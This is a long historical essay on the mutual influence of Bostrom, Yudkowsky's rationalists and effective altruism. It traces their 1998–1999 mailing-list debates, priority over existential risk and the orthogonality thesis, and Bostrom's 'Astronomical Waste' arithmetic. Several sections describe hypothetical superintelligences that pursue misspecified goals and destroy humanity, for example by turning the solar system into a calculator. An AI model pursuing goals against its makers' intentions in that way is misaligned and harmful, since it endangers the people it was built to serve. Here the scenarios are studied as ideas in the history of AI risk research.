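# Nick Bostrom's ties to Eliezer Yudkowsky's rationalists and to effective altruism

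## The people, the groups and the disputed question

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher, born in 1973, who directed a research institute at Oxford for almost two decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is an American writer and AI researcher who never attended high school or college. Between them they built much of the case that machines far more intelligent than people could destroy humanity or ruin its future. They were already arguing about such machines on the same email list in the 1990s, and their followings have overlapped ever since. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good, began about a decade later, adopted their concern and funded much of the work on it. It is still disputed which ideas each took from the others.

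Bostrom supplied the subject's central term, existential risk, which he defined in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. A civilisation that survived but could never develop further would therefore also count. Superintelligence means an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. If the future could hold far more people than are alive today, then even slightly reducing the chance of losing it is worth a great deal, and a superintelligence that nobody could control looks like one way to lose it. Bostrom published a version of this argument in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", though the word longtermism came into use only in the later 2010s.

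### The people and their groups

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came to the subject through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. The Extropians were a transhumanist group of the 1990s with a libertarian streak and a busy email list. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) says that Max More and Tom Morrow started the group's magazine in 1988 and its Extropy Institute in 1992. Bostrom suspects that the list mattered more than the institute's conferences. He names four of its more thoughtful regulars from the mid-1990s, including the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, later a neuroscience student in Sweden. Yudkowsky, who turned sixteen in 1995, is not among the four. Bostrom later founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce, partly to give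 the movement a more academically respectable form.

In 1996 Yudkowsky wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity", an online essay predicting that human history as we know it would end in less than thirty years, once computers began doing the research that improves computers. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its early purpose was to build "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's name for a machine that would stay reliably on humanity's side as it grew more intelligent. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, the AI developer Ben Goertzel (2015) recalls that enthusiasts in those years thought Yudkowsky might announce a solution any day.

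Bostrom earned a doctorate at the London School of Economics and lectured at Yale before moving to Oxford. In November 2005 he opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there with a three-year grant from the technology writer James Martin. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes a small group that at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement and made AI a primary research topic only from about 2011. Sandberg writes as an insider and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* adds that he was one of Bostrom's earliest hires and that both men had belonged to the Extropians. The institute closed in April 2024.

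The blog Overcoming Bias, which started in November 2006, joined the two camps. It dealt with the ways human judgement goes wrong, and its principal contributors were Yudkowsky and Hanson. Hanson was also a research associate of FHI, and Sandberg counts the blog among the institute's own outreach work. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky had turned to teaching rationality because his AI safety research was going more slowly than he wanted, and he hoped to train others who could do it. In 2009 he used his posts to start LessWrong, a community blog and forum, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The rationalists are the community that formed around that forum and Yudkowsky's writing.

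Oxford was also one of the main places where effective altruism began. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers there, launched Giving What We Can in 2009, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2011 and later shared an office with FHI. Ord also worked at FHI, and Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a paper the two wrote together in 2006, before the movement began. Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism that was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, eventually became FHI's largest funder.

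### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Hanson and Sandberg are regulars among the Extropians; Bostrom joins the list during the decade |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky writes "Staring into the Singularity"; Bostrom begins his doctorate |
| 1997 or 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| 1998 | Bostrom publishes "How Long Before Superintelligence?"; in December he and Yudkowsky debate machine morality on the Extropians list |
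| 2000 | Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2002–2003 | Bostrom publishes "Existential Risks" and "Astronomical Waste" |
| November 2005 | **Bostrom founds FHI** |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias begins |
| 2008 | Bostrom and Milan Ćirković publish the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, with two chapters by Yudkowsky |
| February–March 2009 | **Yudkowsky starts LessWrong** |
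| November 2009 | **Ord and MacAskill launch Giving What We Can** |
| July 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2017–2018 | Open Philanthropy makes two large grants to FHI |
| November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, collapses |
| April 2024 | FHI closes |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
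| 2026 | Bostrom works at his own nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative; Yudkowsky remains at MIRI |

Two of these dates vary from source to source. Bostrom's CV puts the founding of the World Transhumanist Association in 1997, while his history of the movement has early 1998. The difference matters little in itself, but it is a reason to trust dated documents over later summaries, even a participant's own, when the argument is about who came first. For LessWrong the usual date is February 2009, but the EA Forum, effective altruists' main discussion site, gives early March. The *Timeline of the rationality community* explains both dates. A trial version opened in February with posting restricted to administrators, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. The timeline reproduces the announcement of the trial version, which mentions plans discussed among "Robin, Nick, and myself".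 These are presumably Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If so, Bostrom had at least some say in how the new site would relate to the old blog.

FHI is more than three years older than LessWrong and four years older than Giving What We Can, so neither the rationalists' forum nor organised effective altruism could have created it. Yudkowsky could still have played a part in its founding, since his own institute is five years older than FHI and he had been arguing with Bostrom since the 1990s. FHI could also have come to depend later on money from a movement it predates.

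### Three accounts of who owes what to whom

The bluntest account is that Yudkowsky originated the ideas and Bostrom put them into academic form. Goertzel argues for it under the heading "Scratch the surface of Bostrom, find Yudkowsky". He finds little conceptually new in *Superintelligence*. In his view, others, especially Yudkowsky, had already made the arguments informally in blog posts and mailing-list messages, and Bostrom restated them with the care of an analytic philosopher. Goertzel compares Bostrom to the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2010 did the same for older arguments about a technological singularity, the point at which machine progress would outrun human understanding.

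Goertzel is not quite consistent about how far Yudkowsky anticipated Bostrom. In his abstract he says that nearly all of Bostrom's core ideas appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking "previously or concurrently", but later in the article he says that every big idea appeared there previously. "Concurrently" is a large concession in a dispute about who came first. He also admits that his summary is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, and says he knew most of the book's themes before opening it because he had read Bostrom's earlier papers. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, also says that the book is not deeply original and that his contribution is its rigour. But it describes the raw material as "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought, which need not mean Yudkowsky's blog.

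A rival account puts Bostrom first. Its defenders cite his papers of 1998 to 2003 and the December 1998 exchange. On their reading, he explained to Yudkowsky in that exchange that a machine could be highly intelligent and still have no motive to act morally. That would be an early form of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. They hold that Bostrom had several of the most important ideas first, but accept that others came from Yudkowsky or from conversations between the two. Supporting this account therefore requires dated texts for each idea. For example, one early message about morality cannot establish who first worked out the speed of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving themselves or their successors.

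On the remaining account, neither man needed the other for the basic ideas, because both drew on the same transhumanist circle and the same older writers. Bostrom credits the statistician I. J. Good with the first clear statement of the intelligence explosion, in 1965. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge developed the idea in 1993 and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, with the end of the human era soon after. Bostrom also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec among those who gave reasons to take seriously the prospect of human-level AI by the middle of this century.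 Yudkowsky's 1996 essay quotes Vinge near the start.

The idea that machines might do harm by following a well-meant instruction is older still. Luke Muehlhauser (2012), then head of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of early thinking about AI risk that includes Jack Williamson's 1947 novelette *With Folded Hands*. In the story, machines ordered to serve people and protect them from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. Muehlhauser describes the plot using Yudkowsky's work on the complexity of human values and Bostrom's phrase "perverse instantiation", which means fulfilling a goal in a way its author never intended. But forerunners are easy to find in hindsight, and the similarity alone does not show that the story influenced either man.

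Another difficulty for the shared-milieu account is that a common background explains shared premises better than it explains a shared conclusion. Bostrom reported that even in 2005 transhumanists disagreed about the singularity, and that some thought progress in AI would probably never bring very sudden or dramatic change. Many people read the same authors and the same list without concluding that uncontrolled superintelligence was among the gravest dangers facing humanity. Each account may also be right about some ideas and wrong about others.

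Priority, influence and institutional support are different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Priority belongs to whoever stated the idea first, even if nobody read him, and can be established from dated texts. To show influence, one has to trace the idea from one person to the next, through a citation, a letter, an acknowledgement or a change of mind after a conversation, and preferably give some reason to think that the recipient would not have found it elsewhere. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had worked at FHI, raised that last problem in reflections he posted beneath his own essay (Garfinkel (2022), *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*). He thinks Yudkowsky's impact has probably been very significant, but he doubts that effective altruists needed Yudkowsky to learn about Bayesian reasoning or cognitive bias, since Garfinkel himself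 had met both in college classes and books before he had anything to do with either community. Support consists of grants, salaries, office space and invitations, which can be checked in accounts and staff lists. It can come from people with no part in the ideas. For example, by Sandberg's figures the reinsurance company Amlin gave FHI £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for work on systemic risk in insurance.

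## What Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote to each other on the Extropians list

Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians email list about whether a superintelligent machine would be good, and much of what they wrote survives. Every subscriber received each message and could reply to the whole list.

### The list and its archive

In *Apology for an Old Email*, about an offensive message he posted to the list in 1996, Bostrom describes a noisy, unmoderated forum where people talked about science fiction, future technologies and society. He says he posted occasionally for a few years while he was a student in London. He had some reason to play down his involvement in an apology, and his exchanges with Yudkowsky are longer and more patient than "occasionally" suggests. In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) describes the Extropians as wanting to push ahead with every kind of technology as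 fast as possible. If that is fair, a subscriber who asked for delay was going against the group's general attitude.

The archive lacks the list's earliest messages. In June 1999 a fellow subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, told Yudkowsky that the list had once admitted only paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky replied that month, much of it in capitals, mourning five years of lost posts and comparing the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. In April 2002 David McFadzean (2002) announced a bulletin board holding every message from July 1996 on. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post introducing a search tool for the old messages, counts about 130,000 of them by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years.

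Yudkowsky was sixteen in July 1996, so the missing years probably contain little of his debate with Bostrom. They matter more for the shared-milieu account, because posts from those years would show what Hanson, Sandberg and other early regulars were saying before either man joined in. Most of the surviving pages from the 1998 debate have an archiving program's date stamp from November 2002, before FHI existed and before anyone had much reason to dispute who came first.

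### September 1998: Vinge's singularity

In 1998 Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea of the singularity from about a dozen people, including Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky, and put them online with Vinge's replies. The argument continued on the list from 6 to 19 September. When pressed to define the term, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible and that people would find the progress after it harder to understand.

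Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly about speed. Yudkowsky had written that computers double in speed about every two years while human researchers do the work at human speed. If machines as able as people took over the research, they would need two years for the first doubling. They would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point computing power would be infinite. Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he objected that if doubling times depended on how much thinking humanity does, they should have shortened as the world's population tripled after 1930, and they had not. Yudkowsky replied that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback and that nobody should expect the doublings to continue forever.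 He added that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could probably build a superhuman intelligence within five years.

In his comment, which bears more directly on the priority dispute, Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He argued that the people who create a superintelligence could influence its values, and that those values would then determine what the world looked like. He thought it was a mistake to assume that a sufficiently intelligent being would rebel and adopt a worthier goal. A superintelligence might have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, and he found such a machine implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build it. In his view, a superintelligence could end up with values its makers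 never intended only if they made a serious mistake.

The comment was on Hanson's web page and not in the list archive, but the archive helps to date it because subscribers were discussing Vinge's reply to Bostrom by 7 September. Bostrom had therefore mentioned the park benches about three months before the exchange his defenders usually rely on.

In September, another subscriber, Mitchell Porter, mentioned "Nick Bostrom's 'singleton thesis'" in a joking post. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In December, Yudkowsky used the word in a message to Bostrom without explaining it. He seems to have picked up the term from Bostrom, directly or through the list, but using it doesn't show that he accepted Bostrom's argument.

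### December 1998: Yudkowsky's case for building superintelligence

The thread people cite is titled "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" The Borg are a civilisation in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species by force into one collective mind. In a side thread, Paul Hughes (1998) asked Yudkowsky whether he would let such a collective assimilate him if it was closer to superintelligence than humanity was. Hughes himself would not. He wanted higher intelligence on his own terms, and objected that Yudkowsky valued the singularity above his own self.

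Yudkowsky, then nineteen, did not trust people's own preferences. Yudkowsky (1998) told Hughes on 2 December that the goals built into people serve evolution, and that anyone who puts survival first is embracing "a set of genetic puppet strings". He wanted a goal derived from pure logic. Another subscriber, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked to see the logic, and the next day Yudkowsky (1998) posted it.

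It starts with no goals at all. Either at least one goal has value or nothing does, and nobody knows how likely each case is. Call the probability that something has value *u*. If nothing has value, no action is better than any other, so that case adds zero to every option. The expected value of an action *A* is then

*u* × *V*(*A*) + (1 − *u*) × 0 = *u* × *V*(*A*),

where *V*(*A*) is what the action is worth if something does have value. Changing *u* raises or lowers every option in the same proportion and leaves their order alone, provided *u* is above zero. One can therefore act as if something matters without having proved it.

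So far the argument does not favour any particular action. Yudkowsky added two further claims, that a superintelligence is the best means of finding out what has value and that it will try to act on what it finds. He called both very probable but too complex to justify in the message. If both are true, building a superintelligence is worthwhile for anybody who does not know what life is for.

This rested on two assumptions. The first was that moral questions have answers that are the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. The second was that nobody yet knew those answers: "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." Yudkowsky (1999) repeated both in January, adding that the true morality was probably as strange as quantum physics and that human instincts could have no influence on it. But he was not certain of the first assumption. When the programmer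 Hal Finney asked whether an objective morality existed at all, Yudkowsky (1998) answered on 4 December that he did not know and could only hope so.

### The exchange of 4 to 7 December

In his message of 4 December 1998, Bostrom disputed the claim of moral ignorance. People may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, he wrote, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If we know even a few simple moral truths, he argued, it no longer follows that we should bring about the singularity no matter what. It might be better, for example, if people now alive survived into the new world. If waiting one year would dramatically increase everyone's chance of survival, he was "pretty sure" that waiting was right. He favoured superintelligence, but hoped that people would have thought through what could go wrong by the time they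 built it.

About three hours later Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he did not *know* torture was wrong. He put the probability that it was "not right" at 90% or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He did not change his position on human survival. He argued that if preserving people really was moral, superintelligences would see that and do it, and if the reasoning was mistaken, they would not be bound by it. He conceded that there would be "a REAL problem" if such beings were not bound by morality at all, but he saw no way to find out without trying. Earlier that day Yudkowsky (1998) had told Hughes that he would defer to a superintelligence even if he knew that it would mean our death. He gave a 98% probability that the singularity was a good thing and a 40% probability that human awareness was.

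Bostrom answered some time between 4 and 6 December. His defenders rely on a passage from this answer, which survives in the pages considered here only because Yudkowsky (1998) quoted it in a message dated 6 December. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent people are very wicked, he wrote, and he saw no threshold of intelligence beyond which wickedness became impossible. A sufficiently intelligent being might well be able to recognise what is good, but it would not necessarily be motivated to act on that knowledge. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and connect them to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

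On 4 December he had denied that people are wholly ignorant of morality. He now denied a different claim, that a machine which knew morality would obey it. This was one of the two claims Yudkowsky relied on to get from "something matters" to "build a superintelligence".

Yudkowsky called the proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if the builders got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted, the machine might try to remove the source of the conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and warned that an overly rigid definition could lead to a machine that keeps people alive for aeons, forbids them to upload their minds to computers or even to relieve their boredom, and leaves them screaming for ever. More generally, he argued that as such a machine grew more intelligent, errors in its first set of values would either cancel out or amplify one another. If they amplified,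 he had no idea where the machine would end up, and he would prefer a quick death to the hells that people would create in this way. He gave a 1% chance that coercing an AI could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination. He thought programmers should have the machine look for correct answers rather than give it a particular set of them.

In another short message from the same morning, Yudkowsky (1998) tells Bostrom that they are "basically in agreement". He is referring only to whether rational debate requires uncertainty, so the message is not evidence of a broader reconciliation.

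The archive, which uses American time, dates Bostrom's fuller reply 7 December 1998, though it was already the 8th in London. He wrote that people must define a moral system that values their own survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and must give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought the machine could work out how they meant the system to apply, even where they had not said so explicitly. Asked what would happen if they got it wrong, he answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the eternal screaming unlikely, and suggested safeguards, such as a clause letting democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because people want to survive. He also called it a moral insurance policy, in case human life turned out to matter after all.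 When Yudkowsky pressed him to say at once how anyone could control a superintelligence, he said he hoped to write a paper on it over Christmas.

The next day John Clark, another subscriber, objected that nobody can outsmart a being vastly more intelligent than himself. Bostrom (1998) agreed that coercion was the wrong method. "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," he wrote, and he proposed choosing the machine's values so that it would not want to hurt anyone.

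### Speed and caution

Yudkowsky mentioned the daily death toll in the thread, though not as his own reason for haste. He asked whether Bostrom, who wanted living people to reach the new world, meant that they should push harder for it, "given that 150,000 people die every day". Neither man calculated whether a delay would be worthwhile. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, a little under 1% of the six billion then alive. If only people then alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it raises the survivors' chance of making it through by more than about one percentage point. Bostrom's example, with its dramatic increase in everyone's chances, would easily exceed that threshold.

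Yudkowsky said he did not morally care when the singularity came, so long as it came within the next thousand years or so, and that probability mattered far more to him than time. He was in a hurry because he thought humanity would probably destroy itself if it waited. He had told Hughes on 2 December that as technology advances, creating a superintelligence or destroying the world takes fewer resources, until one person with advanced nanotechnology could do either. He thought restricting the tools to a small trusted group would not help, because the work would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat.

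They therefore disagreed on a question of fact, whether delay increases or reduces the total danger. Bostrom thought it depended on circumstances, such as the state of nanotechnology. He thought sooner might be a good rule of thumb, but that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky agreed that circumstances affect how much harm a delay does, but denied that they could ever make delay beneficial. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop and might get run over trying to slow down. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard while it was still slow and getting into the driver's seat. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question, and it is hard to see what evidence could have settled it in 1998.

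### Did each man hold half of the later argument?

The thread can be read as one argument divided between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because each made a claim that the later case for worrying about superintelligence depends on. Bostrom claimed that intelligence does not guarantee good conduct. Yudkowsky claimed that values written in by programmers are likely to go badly wrong, and he put this more vividly than Bostrom did on the list. Each also had a belief that limited his worry. Bostrom thought people could probably define the right values if they took care, while Yudkowsky thought a machine left free to look for the truth would find the right values and follow them. Both later argued for something close to the two worries combined, without either reassurance.

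The messages give several reasons to be cautious about this reading. Yudkowsky used his warning to argue for building superintelligence soon and leaving human values out of it, so counting the warning simply as half of the case for danger ignores his conclusion. Bostrom also saw the danger of bad specifications, and conceded that a mistake might be fatal. In February 1999, the programmer Billy Brown imagined an AI that reasons its way from protecting people to blowing up McDonald's for the sake of the cows. Bostrom (1999) proposed giving the machine the desire to interpret its values as its creators intended, which he said would "easily" avoid such consequences. That was too confident, since the builders would still have to instil that desire correctly. Brown's example also shows that Yudkowsky was not the only one worried about badly written values.

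Yudkowsky proposed having a machine search for the right answer without being told what it is. Coherent extrapolated volition, which he put forward after he had changed his mind about the dangers, takes the same general approach but replaces an objective morality with what humanity would want on reflection.

### How close Bostrom came to the orthogonality thesis

Taken alone, Bostrom's December claim is weaker than the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about nearly all goals. He said only that he was "not at all certain" that intelligence implies morality, and he allowed that a sufficiently intelligent being should recognise good and bad. His evidence was wicked people, whose goals are still human. By 2014 his position was broader. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sums it up as the view that there is no special reason to expect a superintelligence to share any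 of our goals and values.

The September example of turning the universe into park benches comes much closer to this, because no human villain would want to do that. So do several messages from a second debate, in early 1999, over a draft FAQ about transhumanism. Bostrom (1999) wrote on 24 February that machines must *want* to respect human rights: "Understanding is not enough; the will must also be there." In response to the suggestion that a superintelligence would improve its own goals, he asked what standard it would use. If it judged a change by its existing fundamental values, it would have no reason to replace them. On 28 February, Bostrom (1999) wrote that an agent can rationally revise its lesser values in light of its fundamental ones, but that the fundamental ones do not change by rational choice, apart from one special case he had described earlier.

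Yudkowsky (1999) rejected this view entirely. He argued that goals are an artefact of human minds and that he could write an AI that started without any. In his view, a mind's choices follow from its knowledge and reasoning, so they will shift as its intelligence grows, and superintelligences probably have no separate goal system. Bostrom (1999) answered that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action, so an agent without a purpose could not behave intelligently. The dispute is partly about words, but it matters to the later thesis, which assumes that one can discuss a machine's final goals separately from its ability to reach them.

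On 3 March Bostrom (1999) gave the clearest version of that separation when he described RatioBot, an imaginary robot that lives on a computer screen. It has a long list of possible states of its world, each with a number for its value, and a module that simulates every sequence of actions up to ten moves ahead and picks the one leading to the highest-valued state it can reach. RatioBotII is slightly smarter because an extra module looks further ahead and sets intermediate goals, but its list of values is the same. The design does not restrict what the list may contain, so one could improve the planner without making the values any kinder. Bostrom did not state that general conclusion, and when Yudkowsky objected that human minds do not work like this, Bostrom (1999) agreed. The example shows that such a machine is conceivable, but not that engineers would build machines with so clean a division,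 or that a mind learning about the world would keep its list intact.

Yudkowsky (1999) offered himself as a counterexample. He wrote that his fundamental values had moved from eating and surviving, to serving humanity, to bringing about a singularity, and finally to "do what is right". Bostrom (1999) found that last goal almost empty, much like an instruction to do whatever is best to do. He also doubted that people's professed values are the ones that drive them.

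Neither had persuaded the other by early March. Yudkowsky (1999) was still content to let beings more intelligent than humans make their own judgements, though he now said he would actively oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity. He reconciled these positions by reasoning that anything intelligent enough to wipe out humanity without risking a terrible mistake could do so despite his opposition. Bostrom still thought that enough care could probably prevent machines from exterminating people. The messages therefore support the claim that Bostrom rejected the idea that intelligence brings good motives before Yudkowsky did, and they show that Yudkowsky resisted Bostrom's view for months. Yudkowsky changed his mind some years later, but these messages don't show that Bostrom was the cause.

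### The paper of May 2001 and the gaps in the record

On 12 May 2001, in a post titled *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2001) told the list that he had a presentable version of his paper on existential risk, which would appear in print the following year. He linked to the full text and pasted in the abstract. He said he had already presented the paper at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, and would present it again at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. Subscribers could therefore read about existential risk, under that name, months before the journal published the paper, though the post doesn't show which of them did. The post is a better guide than the publication date to when the idea arose, and the Foresight talk was earlier still.

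The whole archive has the same limit. It shows that Bostrom or Yudkowsky had said something by a certain date, but he may have said it earlier in conversation, in a private email or on a web page that has since changed. Yudkowsky answered Bostrom in December by pointing him to his online document "Coding a Transhuman AI", so some of their debate took place outside the list. Both had also read Vinge, and Bostrom cited Moravec in the 1999 debate as someone who thought the machines' values might hold. If two readers of the same books reach the same thought a month apart, the dates make it look as if one learned it from the other. People on a mailing list also write at greatest length when they disagree, and if one of them had won the other over at a conference, neither would have needed to post about it.

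## Who published which idea first

Published works have firmer dates than conversations, but Bostrom wrote mostly for journals and conference volumes, while Yudkowsky wrote for his own institute's website, where he needed no editor's approval. Counting only journals would credit Bostrom by default in nearly every dispute, so a fair comparison has to accept any dated document that the public could read.

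### Existential risk

Bostrom's clearest claim to priority is on existential risk. He published "Existential Risks" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, while at Yale, but the draft had been public since spring 2001. In a notice for the draft, the Foresight Institute's *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'", which suggests he thought the term was his own.

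Bostrom arrived at the concept of existential risk by sorting risks by how many people they would affect and whether those people could recover. A stolen car is a personal risk that its owner can endure. Genocide within one country is local but terminal, while a thinning ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. He thought they needed separate treatment because people usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which doesn't work when humanity can't recover from the first error.

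The philosopher John Leslie had already published a book on human extinction in 1996, which Bostrom cites and calls excellent. Bostrom added the idea that extinction belongs in the same class as other permanent losses, such as a civilisation gradually evolving until nothing its founders valued remains. He thought it would be misguided to put the combined probability of all these disasters below 25%. From this he drew a rule of thumb he named Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster.

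Bostrom roughly ranked the possible causes of sudden human extinction by probability. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, then nuclear war, then the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and fourth, a badly programmed superintelligence. Yudkowsky was by then running an institute devoted to the last of these dangers. To illustrate it, Bostrom imagined that we tell a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. For further analysis of this danger, he referred readers to version 0.9 of "Friendly AI", a draft by Yudkowsky.

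Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, finished on 15 June 2001, called this the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, after a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The two men also explain the disaster in the same way. Bostrom feared that programmers might "mistakenly elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal", which is a goal that the machine pursues for its own sake. Yudkowsky warned against "taking something that's a subgoal in your mind and making it a supergoal" in the machine's. Bostrom cites Yudkowsky and uses the same example, vocabulary and explanation, which is about the best evidence in the early papers that he took something from him.

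Even so, Yudkowsky may not have invented the example. He introduced it as one of the failures people asked him about most often, and the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, attributes a similar one to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Yudkowsky was also less worried by it than Bostrom. He thought a machine that understood why people wanted the answer would see that they did not want it enough to die for it. He described two ways the catastrophe could happen. The machine might not look far enough ahead to notice the harm, though he expected such mistakes to become far less likely as it grew more intelligent. Or somebody might, through what he called "sheer gibbering stupidity", make the proof a final goal of the machine, perhaps its only one.

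Bostrom had moved closer to Yudkowsky's view on timing since their exchange of December 1998. He now thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had given the nanotechnology race as a reason for haste in 1998. But ten years earlier, in a book that Bostrom cites, Hans Moravec had suggested that people might have to hurry towards AI for protection against other dangers. Bostrom could have taken the point from either of them, or worked it out himself.

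### The arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste"

The next year, in the journal article *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much is lost by delaying the settlement of the universe. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star could power computers doing 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain does roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer, so one star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or by his figure about 10²⁹ a second.

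For readers who would rather not count simulated people, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star. This gives a total of 10²³ people and a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives for every second of delay.

So far this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew a different conclusion. Delay postpones the settled future, while extinction cancels it. Suppose that future would last *T* years and be worth *v* a year, and that humanity has a probability *p* of reaching it. Its expected value is then *p* × *v* × *T*. A delay of *d* years loses *p* × *v* × *d*, and raising the probability by an amount Δ gains Δ × *v* × *T*. The gain and the loss are equal when

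*d* = (Δ ÷ *p*) × *T*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years and Δ is one percentage point, a delay must last at least 10 million years to cancel the gain, because *p* cannot exceed 1. At *p* = 50%, it must last 20 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years". By the same formula, an improvement of one in a million would be worth a delay of at least a thousand years.

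His more conservative population estimate gives the same answer. A billion years at 10²³ lives a century comes to 10³⁰ lives, and one per cent of that is 10²⁸. A delay of ten million years, or 100,000 centuries, also loses 10²⁸ lives. The size of the population cancels out, so although it makes the stakes enormous, safety beats speed in this comparison only because the future could be so long.

Bostrom openly stated his moral assumptions, which are that welfare should be added up across people without giving each person less weight because there are many, and that the future should not be discounted too steeply. The calculation also rests on a less obvious factual assumption, that the one-point cut applies to the total risk over all time. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction every century indefinitely, it could expect to last only about 100 centuries, and removing this century's risk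 would be worth a delay of about one century, not 100,000. The conclusion therefore depends on humanity becoming very safe at some point.

He also considered the view that morality concerns only people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy the settled universe, extinction takes about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He thought that very bad, but comparable with poverty and disease. If some of them have even a 1% chance of living that long, they could lose an enormous benefit either through extinction or by dying of old age while waiting, so speed and safety both matter on this view. He already had this concern in December 1998, when he hoped that people then alive would survive into the new world.

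Bostrom does not mention Yudkowsky in his notes. He thanks Robin Hanson and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, among others, and starts from an estimate by Ćirković that was larger than his own. Part of the idea is in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), an essay he dated April 1997 and last modified in September 1998. He argued there that a civilisation can have more of whatever it values by colonising space than by staying at home.

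### How longtermists used the argument

Effective altruists adopted Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" but changed the meaning of its title. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase for the cost of delay, but other writers typically use it for the cost of extinction or of a future gone wrong. Carl Shulman, for instance, wrote of the astronomical waste if an asteroid wiped out humanity. The entry suggests calling this "astronomical stakes" instead. These writers often still credit Bostrom by linking to his paper.

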